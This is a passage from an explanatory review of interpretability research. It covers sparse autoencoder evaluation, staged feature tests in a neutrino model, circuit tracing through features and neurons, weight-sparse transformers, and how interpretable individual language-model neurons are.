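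Some of the uncertainty comes from noise that better tests could remove. When Chanin scored the same SAE five times, the single-feature probing scores varied so much that a difference of less than 0.035 between two single evaluations would be unreliable, and the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is below that threshold. A version of the test with 113 datasets instead of five lowered the threshold to 0.004.

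Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who presents a new SAE design also train the three restricted versions on the same data, repeat the comparison over several runs, and report the gap for each score. This would make claims about dictionaries more credible, but an average over a whole dictionary can't show whether a particular feature is real.

### Testing one feature in stages

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model with sparse autoencoders* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of how to test individual features. The paper studies PolarBERT, a transformer for data from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice that records flashes of light caused by neutrinos. The model summarizes each event as a vector of 256 numbers. A small network, called a head, estimates the direction the neutrino came from using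 this vector.

The setting has an advantage over language because physicists can calculate exactly an event's brightness or its share of unreliable pulses. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 features, about 16 of them active per event. They used separate sets of events to train the SAE, find candidate features, confirm them and intervene on them, so that no feature could pass just by fitting the events in which they found it. They set the criteria for passing before each test on new events.

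The stages come in this order:

1. Association. The researchers looked for features whose activation separates events with a property from events without it. A main candidate needed an AUROC of at least 0.75.
2. Selectivity. They matched the two groups of events on other properties, such as the number of pulses and the total light, and calculated the AUROC again. A feature that only tracked one of those other properties would now fail.
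3. Matched controls. For each intervention, they chose 20 other features, or sets of features, that were active about as often as the ones under test. Changing these shows how much effect to expect from changing any feature of that kind.
4. Intervention. They set the feature to zero, or gave it a value from another kind of event, and measured the change in a head's output. The change had to exceed a fixed minimum and clearly exceed the effect of the controls.

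One property was how clean an event was, meaning that few of its pulses carried a flag for incomplete readout, which makes noise more likely. These are some of the candidates from the first two stages:

| Feature | AUROC | Clean events in the top 1% of activations, relative to all events | Lowest AUROC after matching | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 0.913 | 15.4 times as common | 0.818 | Main candidate |
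| 1006 | 0.698 | 14.9 times | 0.699 | Secondary |
| 751 | 0.631 | 6.1 times | 0.550 | Rejected |
| 946 | 0.601 | 15.2 times | 0.510 | Rejected |

Feature 946 shows why researchers shouldn't label a feature from its strongest examples. Clean events were about as common among its strongest activations as among those of feature 640, so the two would probably have received similar labels. After matching, feature 946 did barely better than chance.

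Feature 640 kept an AUROC of 0.911 on new events. When the researchers compared bright and dim clean events, they found that it also responded to brightness, so they changed its label to "bright-clean". They found a similar feature in all four SAEs they trained from different seeds, and it passed every criterion in three of them. When they added artificial flagged pulses to events, the feature's activation fell, as expected from the label.

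Setting feature 640 to zero changed the average error in the estimated direction by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for the controls. Replacing the whole vector with its average changed the estimate by 56 degrees. The direction head evidently barely used the feature.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues tested whether another task would use feature 640 by training a second head on the same vectors to predict the size of the direction error. Setting the feature to zero raised the predicted error by about 36%, far more than the controls did, and the result held for all four SAEs. A feature can therefore have no effect on one part of a system but be important for another, so researchers who claim that a network uses a feature have to specify which part uses it.

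Another feature, number 973, shows why the order of the stages matters. It was active on 41% of events, and its average activation rose with the total light, but it failed the selectivity test because its activation barely distinguished individual bright events from dim ones. Setting it to zero increased the direction error by 15 degrees on bright, clean events, so a researcher who began with interventions could easily have concluded that the model uses a brightness feature to find directions. Raising its activation above the normal value also made the estimates worse, which one would not expect if the head simply used it as a measure of brightness. The researchers concluded that the feature helps to keep the vector in its normal range.

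Only a few of the 1,024 features passed the tests for association and selectivity, and most matched none of the properties tested. The study also used simulated events and a small model. Anyone applying the same stages to a language model would have to decide which other properties of a text to match, such as its topic, length or individual words, and could easily overlook one. Applying the stages to dictionaries with frozen random parts would show how many features pass without having been learned.

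## Can a computation be traced through neurons as compactly as through learned features?

A single feature is only one part of a computation, so to explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of connected units that produces the result. Feature circuits long seemed much smaller than neuron circuits, which was a practical reason to prefer features. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neuron circuits about as small as feature circuits once they measured the neurons in the right place and estimated their effects more accurately.

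### How researchers find and score a circuit

The standard test is subject-verb agreement. A model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". Researchers measure this preference as m, the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one, and look for the units responsible for it.

The direct method is activation patching, which here means giving one unit its activation from the other sentence and measuring the change in m. But this takes a separate run for each unit, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons per token. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which is the rate at which m changes with a unit's activation:

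estimated effect = (activation on this sentence − activation on the other) × gradient

The estimate can be wrong if the gradient isn't constant. Suppose a unit affects m through ReLU(a − 2), and its activation a is 5 on this sentence and 1 on the other. The true effect is 3. The gradient is 1 at a = 5, which gives an estimate of 1 × 4 = 4, and 0 at a = 1, which gives an estimate of 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from 1 to 5. The gradient is 1 on three quarters of that path, so the estimate is 0.75 × 4 = 3, which is correct. The drawback is that researchers have to calculate the gradient at several points.

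They then rank the units by estimated effect, keep the top k as the circuit, and ablate the rest by setting them to their average activations. Two scores show how well this worked:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

The word in brackets says which units keep their own activations while the others stay at their averages. For example:

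| Units that keep their own activations | m | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | |
| None | 1 | |
| Only the circuit | 4.6 | Faithfulness = 3.6/4 = 0.9 |
| Everything except the circuit | 1.4 | Completeness = 0.4/4 = 0.1 |

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Both scores are necessary because models contain backup units. If either of two units is enough to produce the right verb, a circuit with just one of them has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, which shows that the circuit is missing a relevant unit.

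### Circuits made of features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, and treated each learned feature as a unit. They also treated each SAE's reconstruction error as a unit, so that the features and errors together still reproduced the original model.

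Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 units, counting both features and error units, accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating a few features destroyed the performance, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect. However, they warn that the counts aren't directly comparable, because a single error unit is a whole vector. When they removed the residual stream's error units, the circuits did much worse.

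The circuit sizes also depend on the averages used for ablation. Marks and colleagues averaged over the task's own sentences, which all follow a template. These averages preserve whatever the sentences have in common, such as a verb coming next, so the circuit only has to account for the choice between singular and plural.

The researchers kept only 86 units in the circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", so that it was small enough to label by hand. Some features detected whether the main noun was singular or plural and promoted matching verbs. Others detected the relative clause and helped carry the noun's number to the end of the clause. This account is easy to follow, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

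SAEs leave the computation inside each MLP layer unexplained, so researchers also trace circuits with transcoders. The weight of the direct connection between two transcoder features in different layers is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. If these vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0.5), the weight is 1 for every input. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image generators, reports that transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs as accurately as SAEs with the same number of active features, or slightly more accurately.

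### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the best-known version of this method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. This simplifies circuits because one feature can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers.

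Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP layers produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts that excluded very easy ones. That isn't close enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers adjust the replacement to each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values in the original model.

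The adjusted model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. With the attention patterns and normalization fixed, the effect of feature s on feature t (the edge from s to t) is the activation of s multiplied by the weight between them, and the edges into t add up to its input before the nonlinearity.

The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are features, input tokens, errors and possible output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so they mark unexplained parts of the computation. The graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the attention layers moved it. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes can remain, and the researchers group related features by hand.

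The added errors guarantee that the replacement matches the original model exactly on the prompt, so the match doesn't show that the two work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original model.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. The model answered "Austin" to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It could have memorized the link between the two cities, or worked out that the state was Texas and then recalled the capital.

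In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, the intermediate step, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features both promoted "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed this reasoning.

The researchers chose the groups of features before testing them. Inhibiting the Dallas features, by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activations, weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. The model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features that they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

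The swap is strong evidence for the intermediate step because the hypothesis predicted a specific new answer. The changes in other features are weaker evidence because the intervention method guarantees some of them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the model's outputs. They chose their examples from successes, and say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

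*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known mechanism, in which a cross-layer transcoder could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step paths with the same output. This bias would hide intermediate steps, so it is unlikely to explain why the Texas step appears, but it could produce a shortcut that the original model doesn't use.

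### Measuring neurons before the output projection

Ameisen and colleagues noted that the same kind of graph could be built from neurons. Arora and colleagues looked at how small such a circuit could be in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four versions of the agreement task, with 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 other pairs to score it.

They attributed much of the neurons' earlier disadvantage to which activations were measured. Marks and colleagues had used "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation vector. For an MLP layer, that meant the coordinates of its output, V h, instead of the entries of the hidden activations, h. This simplified the comparison with their SAEs, which also used the output, but the output coordinates aren't a privileged basis.

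Suppose one neuron determines the verb, and the matrix V spreads its effect evenly over 100 coordinates of the output. A circuit of neurons needs one unit to preserve the effect, whereas a circuit of output coordinates needs 90 units to preserve 90% of it. On the real task, using neurons instead of output coordinates made circuits about 100 times smaller. This removed most of the gap between neurons and SAE features, whose circuits were still somewhat smaller.

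### A better estimate of each neuron's effect

Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by replacing integrated gradients with relevance patching, or RelP. This method simplifies the model before calculating the gradient. In Llama, a neuron's activation is a product involving two numbers, g and u, which the layer reads from the residual stream through separate matrices:

h = g × σ(g) × u

Here σ(g) is a number between 0 and 1 that increases with g. RelP holds σ(g), attention patterns and normalization factors constant at their values on the current input. This affects only the attribution, and the researchers still score the circuit on the original model.

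RelP also halves the gradient at each product of g and u, because the product would otherwise be counted twice. If g = 2 and u = 3, and we ignore σ(g), the product is 6. The gradient with respect to g is 3, so multiplying it by g assigns 6 to g. The same calculation assigns 6 to u, so the total is 12, twice the actual product. Without the halving, the total would double again at every further MLP layer on the path.

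RelP needs one gradient calculation, while the researchers had used ten for integrated gradients. *RelP* (2025) found that the method also predicted the results of direct activation patching better than ordinary attribution patching did, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement tasks. SAE circuits for MLP outputs improved only slightly, so neuron circuits became about as compact. Neuron circuits also did well when the researchers found them from single sentences instead of pairs. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, neuron circuits were again far smaller than circuits of output coordinates and similar in size to SAE circuits.

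The connections were much less compact. Starting from the 1,000 neurons with the highest attribution, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. That is too many for a person to read in a diagram, even though there are relatively few nodes.

### The Dallas circuit in neurons

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as part of a set of 50 questions about state capitals. They excluded 12 neurons that were active on every task and kept those whose attribution exceeded a fixed share of the output. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

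These groups match the ones in Claude, although the model is different and the method didn't require training a transcoder. But the labels are approximate. One of the two neurons in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, when they suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model named the capital of a different state.

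They also tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on all 50 questions. Changing only its activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of them. A single neuron can therefore have a large and predictable effect, which is closer to the ideal of a single-cell experiment than stimulating whole clusters of neurons in monkeys. But the researchers chose this neuron for its high attribution, so the result is weak evidence of how often other neurons would pass the same test.

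The case study supports a two-step computation, but it leaves most of the circuit unexplained. The researchers selected fewer than a tenth of the 257 neurons, partly because those neurons had labels that made sense. The rest might do the same job less clearly, or do something the six groups don't describe.

### What a small circuit leaves open

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features numerically only on agreement in templated sentences. Their other examples, including addition and antonyms in several languages, show that tracing neurons can reveal structure similar to that found with features, but not that it always does so as compactly. The numerical comparison also used SAEs, not the cross-layer transcoders from the Claude study.

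A small circuit can also consist of polysemantic neurons. If a neuron responds to both plural subjects and Korean text, it counts as one unit in an English agreement circuit, and the test does not reveal its other role. One neuron in the agreement circuits activated negatively on plural subjects in English and positively on what seemed to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. In the addition study, a neuron that contributed to the answer almost only when the sum ended in 7 had a description about years and US presidents. The description came from general text, so it missed the neuron's role in arithmetic.

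Some features in a transcoder's circuit may also be nearly equivalent to individual neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder closely matched the input and output directions of the same neuron. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the features in attribution graphs for every transcoder but one, which had about 38%. In early layers, they made up at most a third.

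A transcoder's neuron features also seem to match the original computation better than its other features do. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder and the MLP layer respond to very small changes in their input. The similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone, but only 0.05 for the other features. The edges through those other features may therefore not reflect how the model computes, although the test doesn't cover larger interventions.

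Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this directly by ablating transcoder features used for addition in Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues had already traced addition in this model to 28 neurons in one layer. Ablating the transcoder features that matched these neurons cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, while other features that wrote to the same part of the residual stream had no comparably strong effect. The transcoder features that mattered for addition therefore mostly corresponded to neurons that had already been identified.

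Features still have some advantages over neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that respond to specific two-word phrases. For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the text that activated the best transcoder feature most strongly contained the phrase. The same was true of the best neuron for almost none of the phrases. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 were active, whereas transcoder features combined several neurons into a unit specific to red. The researchers aren't sure that the model itself represents these phrases and colours as separate units.

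Features can also give more complete graphs than neurons do. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output passes through the graph's units instead of error nodes. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons but TopK transcoders did not, so the advantage depends on how the transcoder was trained.

### Training a model with few connections

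A third approach is to train a model whose own units are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. Sparsity also made the coordinates of the residual stream more plausible units, because rotating the stream would make many of the zero weights nonzero.

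The researchers tested 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well when every other unit was set to its average over general training text. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Ablating a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

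The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP layer process the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

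Another circuit determines how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. This explanation predicts that the model will fail on long lists, because the extra tokens dilute the average. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence than a high faithfulness score on the inputs used to find the circuit.

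Sparse weights also reduce interference. When Ameisen and colleagues looked for feature connections that hold on every prompt, they found many large weights between unrelated features that are never active together. In a weight-sparse model, most possible connections don't exist. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, being certain that these connections are absent is the method's big advantage.

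Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they don't expect to train leading models this way. As a possible way around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. This result is promising, but it comes from very simple tasks.

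Small circuits in sparse models can still be misleading. Some units had other roles outside the task, and in more complex tasks a concept was often spread over several units. The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the models' true computations. The search can select any small set of units that performs the task while the rest are held at their average values, even if the full model works differently.

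In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons per layer but allows only eight of them to be active on each token. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it predicted "eat" with a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons preserved 95% of that probability. Ablating the circuit left 20%, so other neurons could still partly support the prediction. For 15 further prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons. These circuits are small, but the whole model can have at most 40 neurons active per token.

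Because this model's units are known, Korznikov and colleagues could also check how well dictionaries recover them. They trained a transcoder and an SAE on one layer, giving both the correct numbers of total and active units. The average similarity between a neuron's output direction and its closest match was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. The transcoder did better, but even with this information it recovered the neurons only approximately.

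## How interpretable are the individual neurons of current models?

Reading a circuit made of neurons requires knowing what each neuron does, and for several years the evidence suggested that this was rarely possible. The best-known estimate comes from a 2023 OpenAI project in which GPT-4 was given text that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and wrote a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Nick Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure, which required a score of at least 0.7.

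A score like this doesn't show how many unrelated kinds of token a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on two such kinds, each making up 1% of the text. A description that perfectly captures one kind but omits the other gets a correlation of 0.70. A neuron that responds to only one kind could score lower if GPT-4 described it badly or incorrectly predicted how strongly it would fire.

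Better descriptions raise the scores. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that sorts a neuron's activations into separate components and repeatedly revises its explanation of them. On three open models, its explanations correlated better with the real activations than those of methods that write one description in a single pass. The descriptions were therefore partly responsible for the low scores of 2023, although *NeuronScope* still treats many neurons as polysemantic.

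### Cars, dogs and offshoots

Cammarata started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The 2026 essay argues that most neurons in current models are interpretable and that researchers misread the early evidence to the contrary.

Much of that evidence came from the image classifier InceptionV1. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to feed a set of dog-detecting neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stored "car" across the dog neurons so that a later layer could recover it. Such storage is possible. Suppose each picture shows either one dog or one car, a dog activates one of four dog neurons at strength 1, and a car activates all four at 0.5. The activations sum to 1 for a dog and 2 for a car, so a later neuron that adds them and subtracts 1 would be active only for cars.

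But Cammarata says that nothing in InceptionV1 uses the combination, so the car's effect on the dog neurons isn't storage. Cammarata now attributes the effect to ordinary generalization. The researchers showed no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

The neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars may also have a simpler explanation. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, a V shape alone should activate the neuron, and a cat photographed from an angle that hides the V should not. Testing these predictions matters because people can find a similarity between almost any two things.

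Cammarata has a stronger argument, based on retraining InceptionV1. When researchers first studied the network, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this to architectural problems that later designs fixed for other reasons. With those fixes, and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by up to a factor of 300. If networks use the same neuron for unrelated things when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have been the most polysemantic. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had several more specific neurons.

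This experiment varies the supposed cause of superposition, so it is better evidence than a new interpretation of one neuron. It still depends on someone's judgment of what is easy to interpret. Cammarata also calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that well-trained models near full capacity use superposition to compress features in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Her reasoning is that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, with errors that probably wouldn't be worth correcting. Linsefors also points to a method for breaking a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. Most of these points are reasons to expect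 neurons without superposition rather than observations of them. If Linsefors is right, researchers could use neurons as units of analysis inside MLP layers but would still need another way to interpret the residual stream.

For the neurons that still look polysemantic, Cammarata proposes an explanation called recursive generalization, in which a neuron spreads from its original function to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The intermediate step explains why the first and last patterns share a neuron, but it doesn't make the neuron easier to describe, because predicting its activity still requires listing both. After several such steps, a neuron can also respond to patterns that have little to do with its original function.

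### One main job per pole

Cammarata's main estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B. By this estimate, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have a single main job, although many also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

Poles matter because neurons in most current language models can take large negative values. As in Llama, a neuron's activation is g × σ(g) × u, where g and u are two numbers that the layer reads from the residual stream. Four combinations of signs are possible:

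| g (the gate) | u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |

A positive activation adds a multiple of the neuron's output vector w to the stream, and a negative one adds a multiple of −w. Describing the two poles separately is reasonable because their direct effects are opposite, but each pole includes two combinations of signs. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool for examining all four combinations, which sometimes have quite different functions.

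Counting poles also makes neurons look more interpretable than counting whole neurons does. If 90% of poles have one main job, then between 80 and 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole, but those two jobs can be unrelated. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a network stored pairs of features as opposite directions, which is a form of superposition. If a neuron did the same, each of its poles would count as having one main job. The neuron would still be readable, since the sign shows which feature is present, but the 90% figure doesn't rule out this kind of superposition.

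Cammarata gives several caveats to the figure, the most important of which concerns weak activations. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. The more of these weak responses an auditor includes, the wider the range of related concepts the neuron seems to represent.

The verdict on a neuron may also depend on whether the cutoff is a percentage of tokens or a fraction of the neuron's maximum activation. Suppose a neuron's maximum activation is 10, and it exceeds 1 on one token in 100 and 5 on one token in 10,000. An auditor who samples from the top 1% of tokens will mostly see activations between 1 and 5, while an auditor who samples only activations above half the maximum will see none of these.

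Mistakes by the auditing tool push the estimate the other way. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations occurred just before the word "boat", and the tool missed the connection because it looked only at the preceding text. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons did not look like arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations, though this is a looser standard than having a single function. Cammarata treats all such percentages as rough indications, and cares more about why several things share a neuron than about how many there are.

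### Removing, tracing and predicting activations

Cammarata's colleagues have published more systematic tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

They first tested how many neurons matter at once. In each layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for a token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. On a given token, then, most of these neurons contribute little to the prediction. Loss may understate the damage, though. Tigges and colleagues also describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, in which g and u are both negative. As the table above suggests, such activations are often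 small, so a rule that keeps only the strongest ones would tend to remove them.

Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by tracing small circuits around it, finding which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later ones used its output. They identified what each circuit computed and grouped similar circuits into clusters, which they call modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that had far more causal effect than the others. The rest had a few modes. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

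A mode is a type of computation, not a topic. Tigges and colleagues argue that texts which look unrelated may share something that is clear only from what the neuron does with them. Judging neurons by what they do makes sense for explaining a model's behaviour, but it is a different test from the one neurons failed in 2023, when researchers judged them mostly by the text that activated them. Ranking modes by their causal effect makes rare modes look unimportant, although a rare mode may matter a lot on the few inputs that trigger it. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

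They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in three ways. In the easiest test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when it had to distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text. But random text rarely contains near misses. A description such as "US states" would score well for a neuron that responds only to Colorado, because most random passages don't mention any state.

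A judge with 95% accuracy can also raise many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000.

In a harder test, the judge used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, in text where the neuron was highly active. Substituting these predictions for the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the restorable damage. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010, of which 0.008 was restorable, the predictions would lower it by about 0.006. Unlike a correlation, this tests whether the description captures the part of the neuron's activity that the model uses.

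Text written using the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were vague or wrong. A neuron that responds to two different things could still pass this test, because the text needs to trigger only one of those responses.

Descriptions of neurons work best for extreme activations. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions became more precise as activations became stronger.

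### Reading a neuron by its output

Researchers can also interpret a neuron by what it writes, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) do in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Whenever an MLP neuron is active, it adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The context determines how much of the vector the neuron adds, and with which sign.

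To find out what such a vector means, they use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates which words a vector makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text. A small change to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and token t affects the final layer's vector at that token and at all later ones. For small changes, the effect is approximately linear, so a matrix of derivatives describes it. The lens averages this matrix over many pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts:

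J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

The lens multiplies a vector by J_ℓ, normalizes the result and applies the model's output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the lens's reading of the vector. The logit lens skips J_ℓ, which amounts to assuming that all layers use the same coordinates.

Averaging a vector's effects over many contexts separates its general meaning from its use in one context. Suppose a vector raises the score for "John" by 2 in every context, but raises the score for "the" by 3 in half of them and lowers it by 3 in the rest. The averages are 2 and 0, so they show the effect on "John" but hide the effect on "the", which is larger in every context. Hoang and colleagues found that few of the SAE features they tested had one consistent effect. If neurons are similar, a neuron's average effect could be clear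 without predicting what the neuron does on a particular prompt.

The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives that corrupt the average. Their improved version works mostly by discarding groups of activations that give poor readings.

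How interpretable a neuron seems can depend on whether it is judged by the inputs that activate it or by its effect on the output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it asks for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

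Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't count neurons that add one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative, because they never add both at the same time. The lens may also miss some mixtures, because a neuron can affect things that don't correspond to any single word, such as how the model keeps track of its position in a line.

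Earlier work suggested that a model's representations change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to compare neurons in different layers. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This is plausible because what one layer adds to the residual stream stays in the sum, where later layers can use it. This consistency would let researchers compare neurons across layers without training anything, which they can't do with SAEs trained separately on each layer.

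Researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This resembles a population code in which each neuron can be interpreted on its own. A correct description of one neuron may therefore explain only a small part of how the model recalls a fact.

### Larger models use more neurons

Tigges and colleagues ran their removal experiment on only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended it to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers found the smallest share of neurons that they could keep on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

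In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose about 20-fold:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
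| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
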